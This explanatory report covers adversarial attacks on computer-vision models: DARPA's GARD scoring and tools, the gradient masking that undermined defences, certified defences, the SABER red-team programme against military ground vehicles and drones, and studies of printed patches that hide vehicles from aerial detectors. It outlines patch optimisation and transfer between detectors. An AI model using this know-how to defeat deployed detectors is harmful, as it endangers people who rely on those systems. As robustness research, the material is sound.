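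### How GARD scored a defence

DARPA set numerical goals with two ratios. Let $N$ be a model's accuracy with no attack and no defence, $P$ its accuracy under attack with no defence, $B$ its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and $M$ its accuracy under attack with the new one. The ratios are

$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

The defence figure of merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores. DIBD compares the new defence with the existing one, and DARPA suggested using the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues as the existing defence.

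Baidu's object detector was not part of GARD, but its results give an idea of the scale of DARPA's goals. The ordinary detector scored 72.1 on unaltered images and 1.5 under the attack on labels. Training against label attacks raised the score under attack to 21.8, and Baidu's own method raised it to 29.1. If the simpler training counts as the existing defence, DFOM is 27.6 / 70.6 = 0.39 and DIBD is 27.6 / 20.3 = 1.36. DARPA's first-year goals for images were 0.3 and 1.3, so Baidu's method would have met both. The final goals were 0.95 and 3, and reaching 0.95 would have required a score of 68.6 under attack.

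The final goal for both sound and video was a DIBD of 100. A defence can't normally restore more accuracy than the attack removed, so a ratio of 100 is possible only if the existing defence restored 1% of the loss or less. DARPA evidently expected existing defences for sound and video to be almost useless.

Neither ratio measures how much a defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack, because $N$ comes from the undefended model. Baidu's detector lost a third of its score on unaltered images, but its DFOM would have been the same without that loss. DARPA planned to consider false alarms, computing time and energy use separately.

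### The public tools

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced the public release of a testbed, datasets and tools from the programme. The testbed is Armory, from Two Six Technologies. A user writes a short file that names a model, a dataset, an attack and a defence. Armory runs the combination and reports the accuracy with and without the attack. It does this inside a container, a packaged software environment that works the same way on different computers, so two laboratories can run the same test and compare their results.

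Many of Armory's attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM first released in 2018, before GARD began. The library covers evasion, poisoning and model extraction, as well as inference attacks, which recover information about the training data. It also includes defences, so developers can use it to harden models as well as attack them.

MITRE contributed APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of adversarial patches in public places. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern whose presence in a scene makes a vision model fail. Braunegg and colleagues designed these patches to make three public detectors report objects that were not there, and photographed them from various distances and angles and in different light. They found it hard to keep a patch working in uncontrolled conditions, but some patches still worked, occasionally even on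 a detector they were not designed for. Other researchers can use the photographs to test a defence against real printed patches without printing their own.

Google's self-study material teaches people to test defences by having them break deliberately flawed ones, each built on an idea that sounds reasonable. Someone who has seen several plausible defences fail is more likely to suspect flaws in their own.

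GARD's tools could serve military purposes even though military datasets were excluded. Armory's ready-made tests include one on xView, a set of satellite photographs that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency released in 2018. Software that finds lorries in those photographs does much the same job as an army's software. In 2024, as GARD ended, DARPA began passing its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department. It is unclear how many weapons programmes have used them since.

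### Why defences kept failing

Many published defences left the model as vulnerable as before but hid the gradient that white-box attacks follow.

For example, suppose the defender of the earlier linear model, which has 10,000 pixels and an average weight of 0.05, rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.02 before the model uses it. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack program finds no direction that raises the loss, so it leaves the image unchanged and the defence appears perfect.

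An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the direction, then shift every pixel by the allowed 0.01. About half of the pixels cross a rounding boundary and move by 0.02, and the rest don't change. The average movement is still 0.01, so the score still falls by about 5, and the defence has only stopped the standard test from working.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this trick and others in the obfuscated-gradients paper that HRL's patent cites. They examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Some defences hid the gradient by adding randomness, so that each attempt gave a different direction. The researchers averaged over many attempts to recover a useful direction.

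Defences that try to detect attacks have a similar weakness. Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past ten detection methods, largely by searching for inputs that fool the classifier and also look normal to the detector.

Researchers responded by making adaptive attacks a standard part of evaluation, but this helped less than they had hoped. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Inventors may not be the best people to attack their own defences, because they want them to survive and may stop looking too early.

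Evaluators now also check that a white-box attack does at least as well as a black-box one, since the white-box attacker has more information. They check too that an attacker allowed to change an image without limit succeeds every time, since that attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. If either check fails, the attack program is probably broken.

GARD's rules did not fit this approach well. An attack designed for a new defence is partly new, but DARPA told its teams to rely on published attacks. The team running the testbed could adapt published attacks to new scenarios, which allowed some tailoring, but not as much as paying an expert to spend a month trying to break one defence.

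### RobustBench and the remaining gap

RobustBench, a public ranking that academic researchers started in 2020, compares defences under one fixed test. It lists each model's standard accuracy, measured on unaltered images, next to its robust accuracy, measured under attack. The attack is AutoAttack, a set of four methods that needs no manual tuning. One of the four never uses the gradient, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

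In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 46% accuracy under attack in 2017. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, and another group raised the robust figure to 75.28% the same year. On ImageNet, a much larger set of ordinary photographs, the limit is 4. A leading model there had 78.92% standard accuracy and 59.56% robust accuracy, and the second group's method raised the robust figure to 62.12%.

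Ordinary models classify nearly all CIFAR-10 images correctly, but attacks of this size reduce their accuracy to about zero, so a robust accuracy of 75.28% corresponds to a DFOM of roughly 0.75. The best public defences of 2024 were well short of the 0.95 that DARPA wanted GARD to reach by the end of the programme, even though they were tested on a much easier dataset than GARD used.

Much larger models may not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from their experiments that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing went into training. Human accuracy on the altered images also seemed to level off near 90%. Some of the changes had made the original object unrecognisable, so part of the remaining gap is due to the test images rather than the models.

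RobustBench's main rankings exclude defences that use randomness or run an optimisation each time they classify an image, because a fixed attack can't reliably measure their robustness. AutoAttack does not adapt to each defence, so a high score is best read as an upper limit on a model's robustness until someone has designed an attack for that model. RobustBench accepts the results of such attacks when they lower a score. It allows attackers to make only slight changes spread over the whole image, a method that RAND considers impractical against a distant sensor.

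### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot do. The Maryland team made such guarantees one of its aims under GARD.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) put on a firm mathematical footing, is the best-known method for large models. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can't swing far. If the winning label has a probability of at least $p$ among the noisy copies, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

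$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius $R$ is 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of size 0.64 spread evenly across them moves each value by about 0.0017, less than half of one brightness level on the scale from 0 to 255. A sticker covering 50 by 50 pixels that changes each value by 0.5 has a size of about 43, nearly 70 times the radius, so the certificate, though valid, does not cover it.

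Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet against changes of size 0.5, and Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022. The program can only estimate $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per certificate, which would take 100 seconds per image at a millisecond per copy. Choosing a label without certifying it needs far fewer copies, but a small drone would still have to classify every frame many times.

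Other certificates deal with patches directly. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. It compares the labels under different masks and uses a second round of masking to settle disagreements. If the model labels an image correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. For a square patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, it certified 62.1% accuracy, with 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images. A patch attack is closer to what an opponent could do in the field, though a net over a whole vehicle covers far more of it than a small square would.

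A certificate also does not guarantee that the label is right. If a model mistakes a tank for a lorry, that wrong answer can still be provably stable.

### What SABER is meant to find out

SABER stands for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. DARPA says in its programme summary, *SABER*, that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to military systems are largely unknown. The stop-sign study used a moving car, but no vehicle acted on the classifier's output, so the study doesn't contradict DARPA's statement.

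DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains why laboratory results may mislead. Researchers usually gave the attacker the model's weights and direct control of its inputs, without asking how an opponent would get either. They also tended to test single images, leaving out the changes in view and light that a drone encounters and the processing inside its sensor. DARPA concludes that published results are an upper bound on what attacks would achieve in practice.

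That is reasonable for a single attack carried from the laboratory to the field, but it may not hold for several attacks used together. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) quotes the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that nobody has fully explored how an opponent could combine them. Jamming that removes one sensor could make an adversarial patch aimed at another sensor more effective than it was in a laboratory.

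SABER covers the whole chain from the terrain to the vehicle's decision. In a briefing to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) identified eight points where an opponent might strike. An attacker could alter the terrain so that the system collects misleading training data, interfere with the sensors, or corrupt the data on their way to storage. An attacker with access to the database could poison the stored data, and one with access to the model could change it directly. During a mission, an attacker could degrade the data that reach the model, query the model to extract information, or place a patch or hidden trigger in the scene.

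DARPA calls the mix of methods PACE, for physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare. An attack method doesn't have to involve AI, but its effect does. Breaking into a vehicle's computer to steal its model weights is in scope, as is changing them to make the vehicle steer badly. Taking over the steering directly is out of scope, because that would work on a vehicle with no AI. Large language models are also out of scope. DARPA wants to test models that interpret sensor data, which it expects armies to use widely in the near term.

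### A ground vehicle and a drone

SABER lasts 24 months. It starts with four months of preparation, followed by two nine-month exercises, and ends with two months to write up the results. One exercise uses a ground vehicle and the other a rotary-wing drone. Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York.

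| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself over terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
| Measure of performance | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Planned sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar, vegetation measurement | Ordinary camera, possibly a thermal one |
| Light | Surroundings and its own | Surroundings only |
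| Movement | Restricted, along the ground | Free, in three dimensions |
| Attacker's opportunity | The vehicle follows predictable paths | The drone can approach from any direction |

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses. The vegetation measurement compares red and near-infrared light, which living plants reflect very differently. This comparison can help a vehicle tell tall grass from a rock.

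The ground vehicle uses its sensors to work out where it is, label the ground around it and build a three-dimensional map. Planning software then estimates which parts of the map the vehicle can cross, and how certain each estimate is, and sets the speed. An attack that only lowers this certainty for the ground ahead will probably slow the vehicle, which is what DARPA asked the attackers to do. The attack need not cause a specific false detection. The drone has fewer sensors to fool, but attackers placing a pattern for it can't know which direction it will come from.

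DARPA has not publicly confirmed which systems it will use. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, the agency's off-road driving programme. DARPA replied only that the attackers would have to consider several sensors. If the bidder was right, the target is dual-use as well, because DARPA promotes RACER's technology to private investors and says that several companies have grown out of the programme.

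### The red team and what it knows

An AI red team attacks an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. In SABER's red team, several contractors develop attacks, one contractor combines them into a toolkit, and a government team uses the toolkit on the test range. Existing research groups serve as the blue teams and supply the vehicle and the drone. DARPA eventually wants a software agent that takes a description of a system and recommends which attacks to try.

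Bastian told bidders that the red team would have white-box, grey-box, black-box or "hidden-box" access, depending on the experiment. DARPA did not define the last term in its public answers. It probably resembles the "blind attack" described in the GARD call, in which the attacker knows little about the model and cannot query it. The red team gets no passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model weights in advance, so it has to obtain deeper access itself unless an experiment grants it.

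Varying the attackers' access to the model is one of the best features of the design. If a patch stopped the drone in nine missions out of ten when the attackers had the model's weights, but in only one when they had a public substitute, the drone's owner would know that guarding the weights matters more than retraining the model. If the patch worked equally well in both cases, secrecy would offer little protection. Laboratory studies have often compared levels of access, but seldom on a moving military system.

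The exercises are less realistic in how the defender behaves. The attackers learn from each experiment and return with better tools. The blue team will learn what went wrong, but making its systems more robust is outside SABER's scope. In war, the vehicle's owner would also adapt after a defeat. SABER will therefore provide more evidence about how quickly attackers improve than about how long their advantage lasts.

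### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA measures the red team with a single number, AI red team effectiveness:

$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta$ sum to one and reflect how much each factor matters in the exercise. A low $P$ means the attack badly disrupted the vehicle, so a higher ARTE means a better attack. The first experiment of each exercise uses only existing tools and sets a baseline. The targets for the next three experiments are 10%, 20% and 40% above that baseline.

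Suppose all three weights are equal, and in the first experiment the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed while time and cost both score 0.5. The average of the three is 0.6 and ARTE is 1.67. The final target is then 2.33, which requires an average of about 0.43. The red team could reach it by cutting the vehicle's speed to 29% of normal with the time and cost scores unchanged. It could also keep the speed at 80% and cut the time and cost scores to about 0.24 each.

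These outcomes would mean very different things to a commander, yet they get the same score. DARPA says it wants to see a range of trade-offs, and a cheap attack that slows every vehicle a little may matter more than an expensive one that stops a single vehicle. But readers would learn almost nothing about how vulnerable the vehicle was from a report that SABER had met its 40% target, and would need to see $P$ on its own.

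Bastian hypothesises that a red team with the new tools will assess systems better than a team without them, but the schedule compares one red team with its own baseline over nine months, during which it also gets to know the vehicle. Some of the improvement would come from that familiarity even if the tools were useless. Adding a second team that used the old tools in every experiment would show how much improvement came from familiarity, but the published plan does not include one.

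### The contracts so far

DARPA awarded the first known contracts on 1 February 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice, lists BAE Systems' contract at $3,888,370. Lockheed Martin's contract is worth up to $4,699,075 and runs until 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), which also records 51 bids. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company in New York State, announced a two-year, $4 million contract. Its partner is Scientific Systems Company, which works on autonomous systems. The three awards total about $12.6 million.

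DARPA told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense" and confirmed that ways of attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones were within scope. Kitware says its task is to lead the development of physical-world attack techniques. The attacks may well lead to better defences later, but someone else will have to build them. Some of the publicity nevertheless describes the work as defensive, including the headline of Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) and the opening of Kitware's announcement, which promises techniques to protect against attacks.

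If the schedule runs from the February contracts, the ground-vehicle exercise began in June 2026 and will end in February 2027, and the drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. On that timetable, three of the four ground experiments should have taken place by early December 2026. DARPA does not appear to have published any results from them, so there is still no public test of its statement that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings.

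### What GARD published and what SABER can publish

DARPA treated GARD as fundamental research, the kind that scientists normally publish, and expected not to restrict its publication. Foreign organisations could take part if they followed export and security rules. The teams had to give DARPA papers, source code and a testbed that other organisations could use. As a result, anyone can now download the testbed, Armory, and check a GARD defence against attacks developed after it.

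SABER contractors, including universities working as subcontractors, need DARPA's permission before they publish anything about the programme. Only US organisations can take part, and people at the exercises need a SECRET clearance or higher. DARPA's reason is that the results would probably disclose how military systems perform. The toolkit and lessons learned will go to government users. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* names the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency among the partners.

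There is a good case for this secrecy. Within days, an opponent could copy a printed pattern that stops a particular vehicle, while the army might need months to retrain the model and update every vehicle. DARPA could still approve papers on general methods, or on how much performance typically falls between the laboratory and the field, without naming a system or showing a pattern.

Secrecy means that fewer people can find mistakes in SABER's work. Tramèr and colleagues could defeat 13 defences because the inventors had published enough detail for others to attack them. If SABER reports that the vehicle kept most of its speed, the vehicle may be robust or the red team may have been weak, and only people with clearances will be able to look for a stronger attack.

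## Printed patterns that hide vehicles from aerial cameras

SABER's results may stay secret, but other researchers have published tests of adversarial patches against cameras on drones and tall buildings. They disagree about how well the patches work outdoors, probably in part because the patches filled different numbers of pixels in the camera images.

The detectors in these tests have mostly civilian uses, such as counting traffic, mapping cities, monitoring the environment and helping with disaster response. Three of the studies, including one about risks to the US military, used Cars Overhead With Context, a public set of aerial photographs of ordinary cars.

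### One pattern for every view

Like the stickers on the stop sign, a pattern printed for a vehicle's roof has to work in any picture the camera takes. Attackers therefore optimise it over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation.

The program pastes the current pattern onto a vehicle in a training photograph and randomly changes its size, angle, brightness and contrast. It runs the detector on the result, works out how each point of the pattern should change to lower the detector's confidence, and adjusts the pattern slightly. It then repeats this with other photographs and other random changes. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, use an objective of this form:

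$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[S(x,P,t)\big]+\alpha\,C(P)+\beta\,V(P)$$

$P$ is the pattern, $x$ is a photograph and $t$ is a random set of viewing conditions. $S$ is the detector's highest objectness score, its confidence that some box contains an object. $C$ penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, $V$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring points, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights of the two penalties.

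Using one pattern for all views has a drawback. Suppose half of the camera's views are close and half are distant, and the attacker can choose among three patterns.

| Pattern | Hides the vehicle in close views | Hides it in distant views | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |

An attacker who could edit every image would use A for the close views and B for the distant ones, and would succeed 85% of the time. An attacker who has to print a single pattern does best with C, at 57.5%. If $H(P,t)$ is the chance that pattern $P$ hides the vehicle under conditions $t$, then in general

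$$\max_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[H(P,t)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\max_{P}\,H(P,t)\Big]$$

A fixed pattern can match the tailored attack only if the same pattern happens to be best in every view.

### What printing, blur and distance take away

The simulated views also omit details such as a printer's small colour errors. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARMOR*, a study of a defence against patches, that a pattern pasted into an image behaves like a light source, while a printed one reflects whatever light falls on it.

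Distance degrades the pattern more, because each pixel records the average colour of the area it covers, and that area grows with distance. If each pixel covers 2 cm of a car's roof from 50 metres, a patch 1.2 metres wide is 60 pixels across. From 500 metres with the same lens, it is only 6 pixels across, and a fine pattern of black and white dots becomes plain grey. A car 4.5 metres long would still be about 22 pixels long, which may be enough for a detector trained on small objects to find it. Motion blur has a similar effect on the pattern, since it averages the colours along the direction of movement.

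The smoothness penalty $V$ makes the program favour broad shapes that survive this averaging. In digital tests by Woo and Lee, patches made without the penalty reduced the detector's confidence by 33%. The reduction was about 80% with a moderate penalty, but only 47% with a very strong one, because the pattern had faded to nearly one colour.

Attacks that alter a whole digital image can be even more fragile. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) tested a recent attack that first resizes the image. It reduced a detector's mean average precision from 80.3 to 13.2, but returning the attacked image to its original size raised the score to 66.6.

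### Aircraft, frigates and a Jeep

In 2020, Dutch researchers, some of them at TNO, proposed laying patches on top of large military assets to hide them from drones. Aircraft and ships are hard to cover with nets, and a patch that covers only a small part of an object can hide all of it from a detector. The researchers varied the size, position, number and conspicuousness of the patches and concluded that patches were a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. However, they worked with images, and Van Etten (2022) objected in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* that the patches had never been tested in the real world and did not even lie realistically on the aircraft in the pictures.

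The same year, Norwegian defence researchers tried to make frigates pass for civilian ships. Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, trained one network to add patterns to photographs of frigates so that another network would misclassify them. This test was also digital, but the photographs showed the ships from the side instead of from above. In earlier work, the researchers had found that such patterns withstood added noise better than a loss of contrast or resolution. This suggested that the patterns might work less well against aerial cameras, because haze reduces contrast and distance reduces resolution.

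In RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined an opponent hiding a valuable asset from US surveillance. They drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open high desert while a professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. In some runs they attached patches to the Jeep, and in others they laid them along its route.

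Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker every advantage, including complete knowledge of the three detectors. In digital tests, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. In the real footage, they interfered with detection only at low altitude, for instance by making one Jeep register as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera could not resolve the patterns clearly, and the effect disappeared.

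None of the three detectors had a "Jeep" category, two had not been designed for desert, and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. But all three located it in most of the unpatched frames, which was enough to test whether a patch could hide it.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that an opponent might need patches at least the size of football fields to hide something from a high-flying aircraft. Such patches could protect only targets that seldom move. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that an opponent often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide. Their scenario also gave the defender radar images and intercepted signals, so fooling the camera alone might have achieved little.

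The conclusion is convincing for the case they studied, an aircraft at perhaps 25,000 feet looking for a target up to 250 km away. It applies less to a small drone that comes within 100 feet of a vehicle before it strikes, because their patches still had an effect at that range. The 100-foot limit is also specific to their camera and patches. A longer lens puts more pixels on the roof from the same height, which helps the detector but also makes the pattern visible again.

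### A patch can give the vehicle away

Van Etten worked at a laboratory of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies. He tested whether software could detect the patches themselves, first by pasting ten patches from earlier studies onto satellite images and training a detector to find them. The detector scored 0.999 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that drops when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms.

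He then made 24 new patches against a detector of cars, vans, lorries and buses, many of them partly transparent in the hope that they would be harder to notice. He overlaid them digitally on drone photographs taken from many heights and angles and did not print any. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's score from 0.55 to an average of 0.38. A separate patch detector, trained on ten of the patches, averaged 0.68 across all 24. The patches were thus about 24% easier to detect than the unpatched vehicles (0.68 versus 0.55).

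Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to detect. A defender could run a vehicle detector and a patch detector together, and treat every patch as a sign that something there is worth hiding.

Two black-and-white patches evaded this defence. The patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them, while the vehicle detector's score fell to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten suspects that the patch detector missed them because all ten of its training patches were in colour. If so, a defender would have to keep collecting examples of new patches, and an attacker could use each new kind before the detector had been trained on it. An opponent could also lay patches on empty ground to waste the defender's time, much as armies use conventional decoys.

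### On the roof or around the car

The better choice between marking a vehicle and marking its surroundings depends on whether the test is digital. Woo and Lee compared a patch on a car's roof with strips on the ground around the car. Their target was YOLOv3, an older version of the YOLO detector, which had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller dataset of aerial photographs of cars. The attacker had full access to the model.

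| Digital test | Mean average precision | Average cut in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 56.2 | – |
| Optimised patch on the roof | 6.0 | 73% |
| Random patch on the roof | 20.0 | 29% |
| Optimised strips around the car | 7.5 | 86% |
| Random strips around the car | 27.3 | 21% |

A random patch on the roof lowered the detector's precision from 56.2 to 20.0, so much of the optimised patch's effect on precision came from covering part of the car with something unusual. A study that compared its patch only with a bare roof would overstate the effect of the optimisation.

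Outdoors, the roof patch worked better than the strips. In a street filmed from about 40 metres up, the patch reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of normal, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. With the strips, confidence was 43% of normal in one case and 75% in another. Woo and Lee explain that strips work by changing the car's surroundings, so small errors in placement or a change in viewpoint can make them less effective, while a roof patch moves with the car. Strips also can't help a vehicle once it drives away from them.

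From a drone at about 60 metres, results for the roof patch varied much more, leaving between 21% and 75% of normal confidence. Even so, both cameras were above the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. These results may not be new evidence from 2026, because Woo and Lee credit the table of outdoor results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, which described the same kind of street and car park tests. Counting the two papers as independent confirmation of each other would be unwise.

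Woo and Lee also conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow during optimisation makes patches weaker. By their measure, patches trained with weather did reduce the detector's confidence less, with the roof patch cutting it by 54% instead of 73%. But these patches lowered the detector's precision slightly more in every comparison, for example to 4.1 instead of 6.0 for the roof patch. An attacker who wants the detector to miss cars might reasonably prefer them.

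### Camouflage on a model car

A flat patch on a roof does little against a camera that sees the vehicle from the side. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered a whole car with a pattern instead. They optimised the pattern in a driving simulator, with cameras all around the car at distances of 5 to 40 metres and elevation angles of up to 50 degrees.

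Liu and colleagues mainly wanted the pattern to transfer to detectors it had not been trained on, so they built it against four detectors at once. One detector may be easier to fool with a lighter door and another with a darker one, and adding the two changes together cancels both. They therefore split the pattern into small squares and balanced the competing changes within each, so that no single detector dominated. They also chose detectors that responded to different features. Two very similar detectors made a poor pair, and adding a fifth detector to the four brought almost no improvement. To stop the pattern from relying on one spot, they blanked out random blocks of it during training.

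The researchers then applied the pattern to a 1:18 scale model of a car and photographed it at various distances and angles. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence score for the car fell below 50%.

| Detectors | Success in simulation | Success on the scale model |
|---|---|---|
| The four used to make the pattern | 76.81% | 65.71% |
| Other convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% |
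| Other transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% |

Convolutional networks begin by combining neighbouring pixels, while transformers can relate distant parts of an image from early on. The pattern worked on both kinds of detector. Its effectiveness fell by only about 10 percentage points when it moved from simulation to a physical object. It worked slightly better on unfamiliar detectors than on the four used to make it, perhaps because those four were chosen for being unlike each other and hard to fool together.

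A scale model is a reasonable test of printing, curved surfaces and lighting. A camera 1 metre from the model captures roughly the same view as a camera 18 metres from a real car. But 1 metre of air barely blurs the picture, and the test leaves out the effect of mud. The simulated cameras were also much closer than most surveillance aircraft, so the test better represents a low drone or a roadside camera.

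### How far an attack carries to another detector

An opponent seldom has the exact detector, and studies disagree about how much this matters. Before the Jeep test, Zhang and colleagues measured how well attackers with different amounts of knowledge could fool a small classifier of tiny photographs. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier reduced its accuracy from 73% to 8%. One who knew only the training data reduced it to 16%, one who knew only the design to 15%, and one who knew neither to 18%, so secrecy gave the defender very little protection.

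Winter and colleagues found much larger differences among full-sized detectors. They built an attack on YOLOv3 that changes pixels across the whole image, then tried it on other detectors. The European Defence Fund supported the work, but the test images were everyday photographs.

| Detector under attack | Where it uses a transformer | Fall in mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Nowhere | 91.3% |
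| YOLOX | Nowhere | 84.3% |
| DETR | In locating objects | 89.5% |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin version) | In reading the image | 85.5% |
| DINO | In both | 27.3% |

DINO, the most recent transformer detector in the test, kept most of its performance. The other attacks tested lowered its score by less than 5%. But using a transformer in part of the detector didn't protect DETR or this version of Mask R-CNN. DINO was also the most accurate detector on unaltered images and had the largest image-reading network of its type in the comparison, so the test can't separate the effects of these advantages.

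The model used to build an attack also affects how well it works on other detectors. When Winter and colleagues built the attack on the Swin version of Mask R-CNN, which reads images in a similar way to DINO, DINO's score fell by 40.2%. Two of the four detectors that Liu and colleagues used to make their camouflage contained transformers, which may be why the camouflage worked on other transformers. A defender who switches to a newer detector will probably gain some protection, but could lose much of it once attackers build their attacks on newer detectors too.

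Small technical differences between versions of a detector can also make an attack much less effective. An older attack lowered the score of one version of YOLOv3 from 78.7 to 1.9, but lowered the score of another group's version only from 75.8 to 59.5.

Distance matters much less if an opponent can access the camera system and alter its images. Van Lier and colleagues added one faint pattern to whole video frames of military vehicles between 1 and 4.5 km away. They had full knowledge of the detector but made the pattern using only footage from 1.5 km, and it typically cut detection performance at the other distances by more than 95%.

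### ARMOR

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, but a team that sets up a camera at a new site may have only a few hundred labelled images. For this situation, Wang and colleagues designed ARMOR, a training method that generates no adversarial examples. It starts with ordinary fine-tuning, then blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and places patches of random coloured dots on the cars. The detector has to learn to recognise a car without relying on the surrounding road, even when something covers part of the roof. The last stage adds the original images back to the training set so that the detector doesn't learn to treat anything that isn't black as a car.

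They trained it on 780 images of one street and tested it on 63. For the physical test, they put a printed patch, made without knowledge of the defence, on a car's roof. To test motion blur, they used three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors, because driving real cars fast in a small area would have been dangerous. The figures are the detector's average confidence, and a detection normally counts if its confidence reaches 0.50.

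| Test | Undefended | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Motion blur, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Motion blur, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

In the street, ARMOR raised average confidence under attack from 0.38 to 0.75 and lowered it very little on unpatched cars. With motion blur, however, its confidence on clean images was only 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the undefended detector and 0.95 for the fine-tuned one. The scores also varied widely, so ARMOR probably missed some of the unpatched toy cars. Wang and colleagues suspect that blur affects ARMOR more because it relies so heavily on the appearance of the car itself.

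Judged by average confidence alone, ARMOR beats fine-tuning in the street if more than about 10% of cars have a patch. With motion blur, that threshold rises to about 45%, so an army watching a road full of fast civilian traffic might do better without ARMOR.

An attacker who knew about ARMOR would also weaken it more. In digital tests, a patch designed against ARMOR lowered its confidence to 0.62, and the strongest variant lowered it to 0.48, just under the usual threshold. Other defences scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against patches designed for the fine-tuned detector they were built on.

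Lowering the detection threshold may be an easier partial remedy. Under such a patch, the fine-tuned detector's confidence was only 0.14, but its average precision was still 0.95 out of 1 because the cars scored higher than nearly everything else in the picture. A lower threshold would have found most of them. The test used only 63 images from one street, so it is hard to know how many false alarms this would cause elsewhere, but a drone over changing ground would probably produce more.

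### Ten looks at the same vehicle

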